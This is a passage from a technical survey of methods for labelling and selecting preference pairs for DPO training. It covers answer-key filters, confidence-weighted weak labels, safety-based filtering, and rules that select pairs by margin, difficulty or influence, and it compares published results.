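The filter keeps the 350 pairs in the first row. It removes every reversed label, but it also drops 500 pairs that the answer key can't order. The loss is greater with real models. Only about a fifth of the pairs in the size-rule audits were separable, so this filter would have kept 12% to 19% of all the pairs in those audits.

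The value of the 500 ties depends on how well the heuristic ranks qualities that the answer key doesn't measure, such as clear working. If it picks the better explanation in 60% of ties, they are worth $500\times0.2^2=20$ clean pairs by the factor for random flips. At 80%, they are worth 180.

The developer could also swap the labels of the 150 reversed pairs instead of dropping them, which gives 500 correctly ordered pairs. In the 350 pairs that the filter keeps, the stronger source wrote every chosen response, so a student can fit every label by recognising which source wrote each response. After the swap, this shortcut fits only 70% of the labels.

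The filter also changes the mix of prompts. Suppose the prompts fall into three groups of equal size, the success rates still average 70% and 50%, and successes are independent within each group.

| Prompts | Stronger source right | Weaker source right | Pairs kept | Share of the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 90% | 10% | 14% |
| Medium | 95% | 50% | 47.5% | 67% |
| Hard | 15% | 10% | 13.5% | 19% |

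The share of medium prompts in the data rises from one third to two thirds. Losing easy prompts may do little harm, since the student can probably solve them already. Losing hard prompts matters more if the student is better than both sources, because it may still have something to learn from them. Only 237 of the 1,000 pairs remain in this version, since the two sources now tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts.

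The checker's mistakes also end up in the kept set. If exact match rejects 10% of correct answers because of their form, the filter in the first example keeps about 347 pairs, and in 9% of them both answers are actually correct. Those pairs teach the student how to write its last line. Even a fully correct set isn't necessarily better for training. In the reasoning experiments with Nemotron-8B, unchecked pairs ordered by model size helped about as much as verified pairs from a much stronger model.

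A developer can use an answer key to rank some responses that it can't grade directly, by grading what follows them. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, do this for unfinished solutions to maths problems. They have several small models repeatedly finish a solution from a given opening, and compare each model's success rate with its rate when it starts from scratch. For the pencil question, an opening that works out $5\times12=60$ might raise a small model's success rate from 40% to 85%, while one that begins by adding 12 and 17 might lower it to 20%. The first opening is clearly better, although neither contains an answer to check. When the difference is too small to trust, they train towards a preference of 50%, and they discard pairs on which the small models disagree.

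Zhou and colleagues used 280,000 such pairs to train an evaluator, not to tune a model with DPO. When the evaluator guided a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's search through partial solutions, the model solved 78.0% of a set of competition problems, compared with 74.6% for the best alternative evaluator. The improvement probably comes from something other than the comparison with the unaided success rate, such as training on pairs or averaging over several small models. Zhou and colleagues present that comparison as the main difference from earlier methods, but both openings in a pair belong to the same problem, so for any one small model, subtracting the same unaided rate from both can't change their order.

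### Labels for part of the data

Answer keys exist for maths and code, but for most other prompts a trusted label means that somebody has to read two responses. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, collect such labels for a share of the pairs and let a small model label the rest:

1. Take a language model with 125 or 500 million parameters, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score, and train it on the labelled pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.
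2. Score both responses in each remaining pair and mark the one with the higher score as chosen.
3. Train the larger student on these pairs, with each pair's loss multiplied by the small model's confidence.

If the chosen response leads by $\Delta$ on the small model's scale, the confidence is

$$C=2\,\sigma(\Delta)-1.$$

$C$ is 0 for a tie, 0.24 for a lead of 0.5, 0.76 for a lead of 2 and 0.96 for a lead of 4. The researchers chose this form because it is smooth and stays between 0 and 1, but it also has a statistical justification. If the small model's confidence is accurate, its label is wrong with probability $\eta=1-\sigma(\Delta)$, and $C$ equals $1-2\eta$, the factor by which random flips shrink the preference signal. When labels of different reliability concern the same near tie, the best estimate weights each label in proportion to its signal, as $C$ does.

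The argument fails if the small model is overconfident, and it may well be. After training on 30% of the human labels, the small models agreed with people on only 61% to 69% of other pairs. One small model contradicted a human label with a confidence of 0.9999, although the two replies differed little except in where they said to download a tax form. If the small model has picked up a bias towards length, the weighting amplifies that bias, because the model is then most confident about the pairs whose lengths differ most.

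A student's score is how often a reward model prefers the student's responses to those the same student gave before preference training. The table gives average scores over Anthropic's harmlessness data, its helpfulness data and the two combined.

| Labels used to train the student | OPT 1.3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Small model's labels, all pairs weighted equally | 66.7% | 60.8% |
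| Small model's labels, most confident half | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| Small model's labels, most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| Small model's labels, all pairs weighted by confidence | 71.8% | 72.7% |

Keeping only confident pairs helped, and weighting all pairs by confidence helped more. Weighting also requires no cutoff, which matters because the best cutoff varied between datasets.

With 30% of the pairs labelled by people, the weighted method also beat DPO on the full set of human labels in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was the OPT student on the combined data, where DPO with all the human labels scored 71.9% and the weighted method scored 69.9%. In another experiment on the combined data, Afzali and colleagues report 70.3% with 20% of the labels, compared with 69.7% with all of them. The combined dataset has about 70,000 training pairs, so 20% still means labelling about 14,000.

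Labels that contradict people about a third of the time appear to train a better model than the people's own labels. This may be partly because human labellers make scattered mistakes, and a model fitted to thousands of their choices can average some of these out. But part of the advantage may come from how the researchers measured it. Each student first goes through SFT on the chosen responses from its own set of labels, and is then scored against that starting point. Worse chosen responses could produce a worse starting point, which would be easier to beat. In a direct comparison of the two 7-billion-parameter students, which avoids this problem, the reward model preferred the confidence-weighted student's response on more than half of the prompts in each of the four datasets tested.

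The scores for human labels are also unstable. On the combined data, the OPT student trained on human labels scored 64.4% in the comparison behind the table, but 71.5% in another comparison that seems to use the same setup. The weighted method's 69.9% falls between the two. Each score comes from a single training run, so the ranking of filtering and weighting is more convincing than the claim that either one is better than human labels.

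The method did much worse when the small model labelled responses that the student produced during training. A dedicated reward model did clearly better there. The researchers expected this, because the student's new responses differ from the ones the small model learned from. For heuristic pairs, this is a reason to draw the labelled share from the same two sources as the rest of the data.

### Labelling responses that have no partner

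*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim et al., 2025) uses even fewer labels and adds unpaired responses, such as those from SFT datasets. Its method trains on the labelled pairs with an implicit reward, the response's log-probability divided by its length and multiplied by a constant. It then estimates how this reward is distributed among chosen and rejected responses, and finds the threshold that best separates the two groups. An unpaired response with a reward above the threshold counts as a win against an imaginary response exactly at the threshold, and one with a reward below it counts as a loss.

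The total loss combines the loss on the labelled pairs with the loss on the unpaired responses. The labelled pairs start with all the weight, which then decays exponentially to their share of the data. With 600 labelled pairs and 20,000 unpaired responses, for example, the pairs would end with a weight of 2.9%. By then, nearly all the training signal comes from labels the model itself has assigned.

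The main result is that Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained this way with 1% of UltraFeedback (about 600 pairs), consistently beat strong baselines that had 10%. GPT-4 provided the trusted labels. Standard DPO can't use unpaired responses, so comparing this method with DPO also measures the value of the extra text. Giving the unpaired responses random labels would show how much the threshold contributes.

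Lee and colleagues prove that a threshold separating all the chosen responses from all the rejected ones exists with high probability if the two groups' average rewards are far enough apart. For 600 pairs, a probability of 95% and equal spread in both groups, the averages must be about nine standard deviations apart. Real preference data will fall far short of this separation, and the researchers treat the theorem as a conceptual foundation. If the averages are one standard deviation apart and the rewards follow bell curves, the best threshold mislabels 31% of responses, while comparing two independent responses directly gives the wrong order only 24% of the time.

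Using a single threshold for all prompts may also mark predictable answers as good ones. The average log-probability of a response depends on how predictable its text is, and that varies with the prompt. A standard recipe will score higher than an original poem, whatever their quality. Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels much of this difference.

### When an order is not enough

Despite these problems, a developer sometimes needs to know whether a single response is acceptable. In safety training, the model should usually refuse a harmful request, and a pair can be ordered correctly even if neither response is a refusal.

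*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to classify every response in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF as safe or unsafe. The policy covered dangerous content, hate speech, sexual content and harassment. GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe.

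These figures reflect different problems. The PKU-SafeRLHF labels mark the safer of two responses, but often both are harmful. Instructions for making a weapon with one step missing are safer than complete ones, but nobody would want a model to give them. In HH-RLHF, a rejected response is often just the less helpful one, and it may be the safer of the two. The researchers describe the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as "effectively inverted", which overstates the problem, because the labels still mark the less harmful response as better.

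The filter kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. It works like the four-way answer check, but tests for safety instead of correctness. Of the 92,840 pairs, 10,931 (12%) passed.

It is less clear whether the discarded PKU-SafeRLHF pairs were useless. In the heading experiment by Geng and colleagues, a model learned to write more headings from pairs in which both responses had fewer headings than the model already wrote. Pairs of two harmful responses could likewise push a model towards safer responses. But these pairs contain no example of a refusal, and if the developer first runs SFT on the chosen responses, the model learns to imitate harmful text. An absolute label is therefore most useful when training includes SFT, or when the desired behaviour is missing from both responses.

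Because so few chosen responses pass the filter, the judge's mistakes make up a large share of those that do. Suppose GPT-4o-mini classifies 95% of safe responses and 95% of unsafe responses correctly. It labels 82.2% of the PKU-SafeRLHF chosen responses unsafe, which would mean that about 86% really are. It would wrongly pass 5% of those unsafe responses, and they would make up 24% of the chosen responses that pass. Someone could check for this by reading about a hundred of the surviving pairs.

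Kumar and colleagues trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on the filtered data, starting from versions without built-in safety behaviour. They ordered the pairs from easy to hard, trained on them in three stages, and replaced the reference model after each of the first two. Compared with standard DPO, this method lowered the rate of harmful responses on unfamiliar prompts by 13.6 percentage points and the success rate of five jailbreak attacks by 16.5 points.

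These gains reflect the training method, not the filter, because standard DPO used the same filtered pairs. Measuring the filter's effect would also require training on the original 92,840 pairs and on a random 10,931 of them. A different judge should then grade the results, because GPT-4o-mini both filtered the pairs and labeled which of the trained models' responses were harmful.

### A good selector need not build good pairs

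Developers often use trusted labels to tune a score that picks the best of several responses, then use the same score to build preference pairs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that this can go wrong. Building pairs depends as much on the bottom of the score's ranking as on the top, whereas picking a response depends only on the top.

Suppose a model proposes three designs for a machine part. Design A meets all requirements, B has the right weight but can't be manufactured, and C can be manufactured but is far too heavy. Two scores both rank A first, so they are equally good at picking a design, but one ranks B last and the other ranks C last. If we pair the top-ranked design with the bottom-ranked one, the first score gives A over B, which teaches the model to design parts that can be manufactured, and the second gives A over C, which teaches it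 to keep the weight down. The score affects DPO training only through the pairs it selects.

The researchers tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that designs engine geometries. A design meets the target if it is feasible, which means printable and within the permitted dimensions, and if its mass is close to a given budget. A solver checks both conditions and supplies the trusted labels. A learned critic estimates feasibility with a score $s_F$ and closeness to the mass budget with a score $s_M$, and combines them as

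$$r=w\,s_F+s_M.$$

For each of 1,000 requirements, the model produced 16 designs. The top four by $r$ were the chosen responses and were paired with the bottom four, which gave 4,000 pairs for each value of $w$. The researchers also tried a hard gate, which ranks designs by mass but puts any the critic classifies as infeasible at the bottom. All rules used the same training recipe, with three runs each.

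In the table, the selector score is the share of separate validation requirements for which the top-ranked of 16 designs met the target before training. The feasibility contrast is the share of feasible designs among the chosen responses minus the share among the rejected ones. The mass contrast is how much closer the chosen designs came to the budget than the rejected ones, on a logarithmic scale. The last two columns give success rates after training, for a single design and for the best of 16, picked by the same procedure in each case.

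| Ranking rule | Selector score | Feasibility contrast | Mass contrast | Single design | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with $w=1$ | 0.090 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.134 | 0.596 |
| Sum with $w=0.1$ | 0.134 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.312 | 0.770 |
| Sum with $w=0.005$ | 0.238 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.258 | 0.571 |
| Hard gate | not given | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.311 | 0.758 |

The choice of pairs matters a great deal, since the success rate for single designs was 0.311 with the hard gate's pairs and 0.134 with the plain sum's. But the plain sum was also a poor selector, so this comparison doesn't show that a good selector can build bad pairs. The sum with $w=0.005$ is better evidence of that. It was the best selector of the 13 weights tried, but the model trained on its pairs reached only 0.571 with the best of 16, well below the hard gate's 0.758. The researchers had predicted a difference of at most 0.04.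 With $w=0.1$, the sum was a much worse selector, yet its pairs trained a model as good as the hard gate's.

The contrasts suggest why. The critic's feasibility scores vary about ten times as much as its mass scores, so with $w=1$ feasibility dominates the ranking and the pairs carry little information about mass. With $w=0.005$, feasibility can presumably still decide the order of the top few designs, whose masses are all close to the budget, but it has almost no influence at the bottom, where the mass errors are large. The model therefore learns about mass from these pairs but very little about feasibility. After training, only 66% of its designs were feasible, compared with 80% for the hard gate.

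The $w=0.005$ pairs looked best when judged by the trusted label for the whole target. About 10.1% of their chosen designs met the target, compared with 8.9% for the hard gate, and none of the rejected designs did. A developer who compared the datasets by how often a pair preferred a successful design to a failed one would have picked the wrong dataset. Most pairs had two failed designs, and what the student learned depended heavily on how those failures differed.

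Cieślak and Łubiński also prove a limit on how far two sets of pairs can differ in their effect on the loss. If two sets of equal size share a fraction $o$ of their pairs, and the log-probability ratios of the two responses in a pair never differ by more than $R$, the average DPO losses differ by at most

$$\beta R\,(1-o).$$

Two rules that build nearly the same pairs therefore give nearly the same training objective. Low overlap does not predict whether results will differ, since the pairs built with $w=0.1$ had only 15% overlap with the hard gate's pairs and worked equally well.

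The researchers then tried to choose $w$ without trusted labels, by balancing the critic's estimates of the two contrasts. For the engine designs, this gave a weight of about 0.075, close to the one that had worked. This method failed in a preregistered test in which models wrote signal-processing programs for heart recordings. For Phi, the only one of three model families with informative results, the best-of-16 success rate was 0.523 with the weight chosen this way and 0.715 with the hard gate. The weight tuned for selection did as well as the gate, at 0.719, and the two shared 80% of their pairs. So a good selector can also build good pairs, but the developer has to check that it does.

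The difference between the plain sum and the hard gate disappeared on GSM8K, where the target was a correct answer in the required format. After training, 64.7% of single answers met the target with the plain sum's pairs and 64.2% with the hard gate's. The two sets of pairs were almost equivalent, with chosen answers meeting the target in 52.1% and 52.0% of pairs, and rejected answers in 7.9% and 8.0%.

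## Selection by margin, difficulty and influence

A developer without trusted labels can rank pairs by other measures, for example the gap between the two responses' reward model scores, or how easily a model learns the label. Published selection rules contradict one another. Some keep the pairs with the widest gaps, others favor moderate gaps, and one keeps the pairs whose labels conflict most with a trained model's predictions. For most of these rules, published experiments show that training on the selected pairs worked better than training on the full dataset.

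Beating the full dataset is weak evidence that a selection rule works, because a smaller dataset also means fewer training steps, and too many steps can do harm. A better control is a random subset of the same size, trained with the same recipe. In *Less is More*, training on 2,000 random pairs of Reddit summaries gave a win rate of 46.5%, compared with 36.75% for all the pairs, so a rule could have beaten the full dataset without selecting anything useful. On UltraFeedback, the random subset did worse than the full dataset. Llama 3 8B had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 12.3% when trained on 6,000 random pairs and 17.3% when trained on all of the roughly 60,000 pairs. A selected subset of 6,000 that only matched the full dataset would therefore have beaten the random one by 5 points.

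### Wide gaps and their limits

*Less is More* favours pairs with a large external margin and a large implicit margin. The method works as follows:

1. Train a small model with DPO on 2,000 pairs drawn at random from the dataset.
2. For every pair, compute that model's implicit margin and a reward model's external margin.
3. Convert each margin to a number between 0 and 1. Margins of −2 or less become 0, margins at or above an upper limit become 1, and the scale is linear in between.
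4. Combine the two numbers, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and keep the pairs with the highest result:

$$\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose the upper limit is 8. A pair with margins of 4 and 4 gets 0.6 for each and a combined score of 0.69. A pair with margins of 6 and 0 gets 0.8 and 0.2, which combine to 0.50. The rule therefore scores moderate support from both sources higher than strong support from one. A margin of zero counts against the label because it converts to 0.2, which is below the neutral value of 0.5.

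The formula assumes the two sources make independent errors. The researchers found almost no correlation between external and implicit margins on their datasets, and took this as a reason to combine them. But two good measures of the same quality should correlate, so at least one of the margins must measure it poorly.

Larger margins make a label more trustworthy. Suppose the true gaps and the reward model's errors are both normally distributed, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The order is then right 92% of the time when the reward model gives a margin of 4, but only 64% of the time when the margin is 1. The true gap behind a measured margin of 4 is only 2 on average, because large measured margins tend to include errors that increase them. The researchers count this exaggeration as a benefit, since label noise weakens the preference the model learns and selection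 by margin strengthens it again. This helps only with the strength of the learned preference, and selection also amplifies the reward model's biases.

They compared the rules by training Llama 3.2 3B on 2,000 pairs at a time. GPT-4 judged the responses.

| Pairs used for training | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Largest external margins | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
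| Largest implicit margins | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Highest combined score | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| All pairs | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

Selecting the pairs with the largest implicit margins did much worse than random selection on summaries, and selecting those with the largest external margins did slightly worse on dialogue. The combined score beat random selection on all three datasets. It reached 83.25% on summaries, far above either margin alone, probably because each margin excludes pairs that the other wrongly scores highly.

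The researchers tested the combined rule with 6,000 pairs on two datasets, using two starting versions of Llama 3 8B. The rule beat a random subset by 4.9 to 10.1 percentage points in length-controlled win rate, and the full dataset by 1.4 to 4.1 points. They also used it when the model generated new pairs in each round of training. Keeping 5,000 of 20,000 pairs per round raised the instruction-tuned model's final score from 44.5% to 48.5%, but that comparison did not include a random selection of 5,000 pairs.

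Training on pairs with wide margins can also degrade a model's output. When $\beta$ was lowered from 0.1 to 0.01, models trained on pairs with the largest margins of one kind sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. In an extreme form of likelihood displacement, a Mistral model's log-probability fell from −400 to −1,400 for the chosen responses and from −600 to −4,600 for the rejected ones. A lower learning rate or a single pass through the data avoided the problem.

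He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, prefer moderate score gaps between good responses. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scores each response from 0 to 9. They keep a pair if the scores differ by 2 or 3 and the chosen response scores at least 8, so the rejected response scores 5 to 7. Each pair combines one of the student's own responses with one from another model, and either can be the chosen response.

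With equal numbers of pairs, those with a score gap of 2 or 3 beat those with a gap of 1 by 1.3 points on average and those with a gap of 4 or more by 5.4 points. On this scale, a gap of 4 forces the rejected response down to 5 or below, so poor rejected responses could explain the result for the widest gaps as well as the gap does. The quality of the chosen response mattered more than the gap. Pairs with a chosen score of at least 8 beat pairs with a chosen score of 6 or less by 9.4 points, although both groups had the same distribution of gaps.

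He and colleagues then added their rules one at a time, always training on 14,000 pairs.

| Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Scored individually, no selection by gap or quality | 42.15 |
| With moderate gaps | 42.60 |
| With high-scoring chosen responses | 43.96 |
| With one response from the student and one from another model | 44.61 |
| With prompts on which different models score alike | 45.68 |

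The margin rule contributed less than half a point of the 3.5-point improvement. The order of the steps could affect how much each one contributed, but the table gives little reason to focus on the margin alone.

The tests of mixed sources by He and colleagues bear directly on heuristic labels. The average over three benchmarks was 29.4 when either source could supply the chosen response, 23.4 when the student always supplied it, and 15.9 when another model always did. The student scored about 16.9 before this training. They suspect that a fixed source lets the model learn superficial patterns. Curci and colleagues raised the same concern about pairs from two models, and it appears here even though every pair had also passed through a judge.

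Preference pairs are usually made from the highest- and lowest-scoring of several responses to a prompt. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of responses from 5 to 200 and found that this procedure did not steadily improve the model and often made it worse.

To find out which responses to pair, they calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards for each prompt. They took the responses with rewards closest to $\mu$, $\mu\pm\sigma$ and $\mu\pm2\sigma$, along with those with the highest and lowest rewards. These seven responses give 21 possible pairs. Training four models on each kind of pair produced 84 results.

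Chosen responses worked best when they came from the top, at the maximum or near $\mu+2\sigma$, and rejected responses worked best near $\mu-2\sigma$, above the minimum. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu-2\sigma$ gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than the usual procedure. Pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu+\sigma$ gave only 34.6%. The pair with the widest gap had the lowest training loss of the six tracked, so the model learned it easily but gained less from it. The worst of 200 responses may be a broken output or one that the reward model scored wrongly, and neither is a good example of what to avoid.

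Xiao and colleagues turn this into a simpler rule. They draw $n$ responses, choose the best of all $n$ and reject the worst of five random ones. They describe the worst of five as a substitute for $\mu-2\sigma$, but for normally distributed rewards it lies at about $\mu-1.2\sigma$ on average. The rule worked in practice even though it rejects responses closer to the mean than the analysis recommends, which suggests that the exact position of the rejected response doesn't matter much.

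With this rule, more responses generally helped. At 400 per prompt, the Llama model reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the usual procedure in the researchers' own runs. However, an earlier paper had reported 48.2% for the usual procedure with only five responses. The new rule mainly prevents the damage from drawing many responses, and sampling 80 times as many seems to add little beyond that. A comparison with randomly paired responses would be useful, since the unsuccessful narrow pair took both responses from the top of the range.

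### Easy pairs and hard pairs

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how hard preference pairs are for a model to learn. For each of 300 held-out pairs, they recorded the training step after which a model reliably preferred the chosen response. The pairs fell in much the same order across four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and across different samples of training data. This supports the idea that some pairs are harder than others, whatever the reason.

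Their rule, Selective DPO, estimates the difficulty more cheaply:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a model with DPO on each.
2. Use each model to compute the DPO loss on every pair in the half that it did not see.
3. Repeat with two more random splits and average each pair's three losses.
4. Keep the pairs with the lowest losses and train on them from easiest to hardest.

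On UltraFeedback, keeping half the pairs raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for a Mistral 7B model and from 18.2% to 24.9% for a Llama 3 8B model. After the researchers removed the hard pairs, random order worked about as well as easy-to-hard order, so most of the gain came from removing pairs.

These gains are large, but the main comparison doesn't include a randomly chosen half of the data as a baseline. The researchers also chose the 50% cutoff using results on the same AlpacaEval 2 prompts they later used for testing, although with a different judge. The method also improved Arena-Hard scores (from 10.4% to 17.0% for Mistral), so the choice of cutoff probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The researchers acknowledge that the method tends to favour longer responses.

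Selecting pairs for low loss is nearly the same as selecting them for large implicit margin, because the loss falls as the margin rises. Selective DPO therefore keeps the pairs with the largest implicit margins, as measured by models that had not trained on them.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* recommends the opposite. Its method computes each pair's implicit margin using a preference-tuned model and that model's earlier checkpoint, then trains a separate student on the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins.

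The researchers justify selecting small-margin pairs by DPO's gradient weight. Among pairs with a margin of zero or more, the weight is greatest at zero, so they expect the student to learn most from pairs near zero. This argument has two weaknesses. First, the margins come from the model that selects the pairs, while the student starts with the same weight on every pair. Second, the ranking keeps the sign, so a margin of −3 counts as smaller than 0.1. If the selecting model disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, every selected pair has a negative margin, which the researchers consider undesirable because it indicates a reversed preference.

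The rule still did slightly better than chance. The table gives length-controlled win rates for Tülu 3 8B after DPO.

| Dataset | Lowest 10% by implicit margin | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

The lead over random pairs is about one point in each of the four comparisons. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of prompts alone. One such lead would be weak evidence, but four in the same direction are more encouraging.

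Reward models trained on the selected pairs had higher overall accuracy than those trained on random pairs on all four datasets, but lower accuracy on reasoning in three of them. On RLHFlow, the reasoning score was 69.9% with the selected pairs and 75.6% with random ones. Because the rule tends to pick long responses, a further test used the longest 10% of Skywork pairs. Length alone accounted for a little over a quarter of the gain over random selection.

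The reward model did worse when trained on pairs from further down the ranking. It scored 70.6% with the lowest 10% of SHP and 62.8% with the lowest 5%. Too little data is probably not the cause, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and fewer than 8,000 pairs were enough to reach 75.9% on Skywork. Perhaps the pairs at the very bottom are mostly mislabelled, while those slightly higher are hard but correctly labelled.

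A small invented set shows why an implicit margin can't separate these cases. Suppose a developer can keep two of the following four pairs.

| Pair (chosen over rejected) | Label | External margin | Implicit margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "43 pencils" over "77 pencils" | Right | 4 | 3 | 0.05 |
| B: a clear explanation over a slightly less clear one | Right | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| C: a sound proof over one with a subtle gap | Right | 3 | −1 | 1.31 |
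| D: a long false answer over a short true one | Wrong | −3 | −2.5 | 2.58 |

A rule that favors large external margins selects A and C. A rule that favors the lowest implicit margins selects D and C, while choosing the implicit margins closest to zero, regardless of sign, would select B and C. Selective DPO selects A and B. The combined rule from *Less is More*, again with an upper limit of 8, selects A and C, though C is only narrowly ahead of B, at 0.10 to 0.07.

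C is hard and D is mislabelled, but both have a negative implicit margin, which shows only that the model ranks the responses in the opposite order from the label. The external judge distinguishes them here because it can follow the proof. A weaker judge might miss the gap in the rejected proof and give C a negative margin as well.

Gao and colleagues tested whether mislabeled pairs or hard pairs cause the drop in performance. When they flipped the labels of the 40% of pairs with the highest losses, the drop remained. They conclude that wrong labels are not the main cause and that hard pairs exceed what the model can learn.

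The test rules out less than this. Let $e$ be the share of wrong labels among the hard pairs. Flipping every label in this group changes the share to $1-e$, which is lower only if $e$ is above one half. If 30% of the hard labels were wrong, flipping would leave 70% wrong. By the factor for random flips, 100 near ties with 30% noise are worth only 16 clean ones, so the group could be very noisy and still be made worse by flipping. In the example above, flipping the two pairs with the highest losses would correct D and spoil C.

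In a more selective test, a reward model decided which labels to flip, and the Llama model's score rose only from 18.2% to 19.1%. This is better evidence that labeling errors aren't the whole problem, provided the reward model found most of them.

The best evidence for a limit on what a model can learn comes from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. As training moved from easy pairs to hard ones, performance peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and after 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. It isn't clear why a larger model would benefit from more of the hard pairs if they were just mislabelled. But the models reached harder pairs only after more training, so the larger model might just tolerate more training on this dataset. The peaks also come from curves fitted to noisy scores. Training each model on random subsets of the same lengths would separate the effect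 of difficulty from the effect of training length.

### Influence on validation data

Margins and losses are indirect signs that a pair will be useful. Zhang and colleagues try to estimate the usefulness itself, as the change in performance on a validation set when one pair joins the training data. Measuring this exactly would mean training a new model without each pair in turn. The influence function approximates it from gradients:

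$$\text{influence}(d)=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell(d),$$

where $\ell(d)$ is the DPO loss on pair $d$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the average loss on the validation pairs. A small training step on $d$ moves the model against the gradient of $\ell(d)$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the same step also lowers the validation loss. If they point in opposite directions, training on the pair raises it. The full formula includes the curvature of the loss, which the researchers leave out because it is too expensive to compute.

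They calculated the influence of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs on 3,000 validation pairs, using models of 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. They then divided the training pairs into thirds, continued training on each third, and measured the loss on 300 test pairs.

Training on the third of pairs with the lowest influence raised the test loss, as expected. Training on the highest third unexpectedly lowered the test loss at first and then raised it, while the average implicit margin kept growing. The researchers explain this as overfitting, in which the margins of a few test pairs become very large while those of many others shrink. Increasing an already large margin hardly lowers the loss, so the shrinking margins raise it overall. Training on the middle third lowered the test loss steadily.

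The estimate is also accurate only for a small step, so the original influence values might no longer apply after long training on the highest third. Recalculating them during training would show how much this matters.

Exact influence took about 10 hours for the 5,000 pairs on the 1-billion-parameter model. The cheap substitute takes about 5 minutes and works as follows:

1. Train the student on the training pairs for a short period.
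2. Make an auxiliary model by training on the validation pairs.
3. For each training pair, compute the student's DPO loss minus the auxiliary model's loss. A large difference means that learning from the validation pairs also made this pair easier.
4. Compute the student's implicit margin on the pair.
5. Keep the pair only if both numbers fall within their middle ranges, then retrain the student on the selected pairs.

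The sets chosen by the substitute and by exact influence shared 70% to 78% of their pairs, measured against the smaller set. This overlap is less meaningful if both methods keep most of the data, since two unrelated selections that each keep 64% of the pairs would already share 64% by chance. Win rates after training are a more useful check, and for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, they were about the same for both methods.

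The following figures are length-controlled win rates on UltraFeedback prompts against the same model before DPO. Each subset contains 64% of the training pairs for the first two models and 56% for the third.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.6 | 61.4 | 75.3 |
| Random subset | 74.8 | 61.5 | 76.0 |
| Selected by reward model | 82.7 | 64.2 | 81.5 |
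| Selected by the influence substitute | 84.0 | 67.3 | 86.1 |

The substitute beat a random subset by 6 to 10 points. Using a reward model gave much of the same gain, especially for Llama, where the two differed by just over a point.

A Llama model trained only on the pairs that the substitute dropped still beat its starting point on 64.3% of prompts. These pairs were less useful than the selected ones, but there were also fewer of them, so measuring how much less useful they were would require a comparison with a random subset of the same size.

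A training pair's influence depends on how the validation pairs are labelled. If their labels come from a heuristic that favours long answers, training pairs that make the model's answers longer will have positive influence. A developer who has a few hundred pairs with trusted labels could instead use those for validation, and look for heuristically labelled pairs that move the model in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues used about 12,000 validation pairs, or 20% of UltraFeedback, so it is unclear whether a few hundred would be enough.

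### Why the rules disagree

The table lists results for the four rules that choose from a fixed dataset. Gains are in percentage points of length-controlled win rate. The last row comes from the Llama column above and uses a different opponent from the others, so its figures aren't directly comparable.

| Rule | Share kept | Source of the implicit margin or loss | Gain over random subset | Gain over all pairs |
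|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined margin | 10% | Small model trained on 2,000 pairs from the dataset | 4.9 to 10.1 | 1.4 to 4.1 |
| Low validation loss | 50% | Models trained on the other half of the dataset | No comparison in the main results | 6.7 and 12.0 |
| Low implicit margin | 10% | Separate model, already preference-tuned | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.0 to 2.4 |
| Medium influence, by substitute | 64% | The student after brief training | 9.1 | 6.4 |

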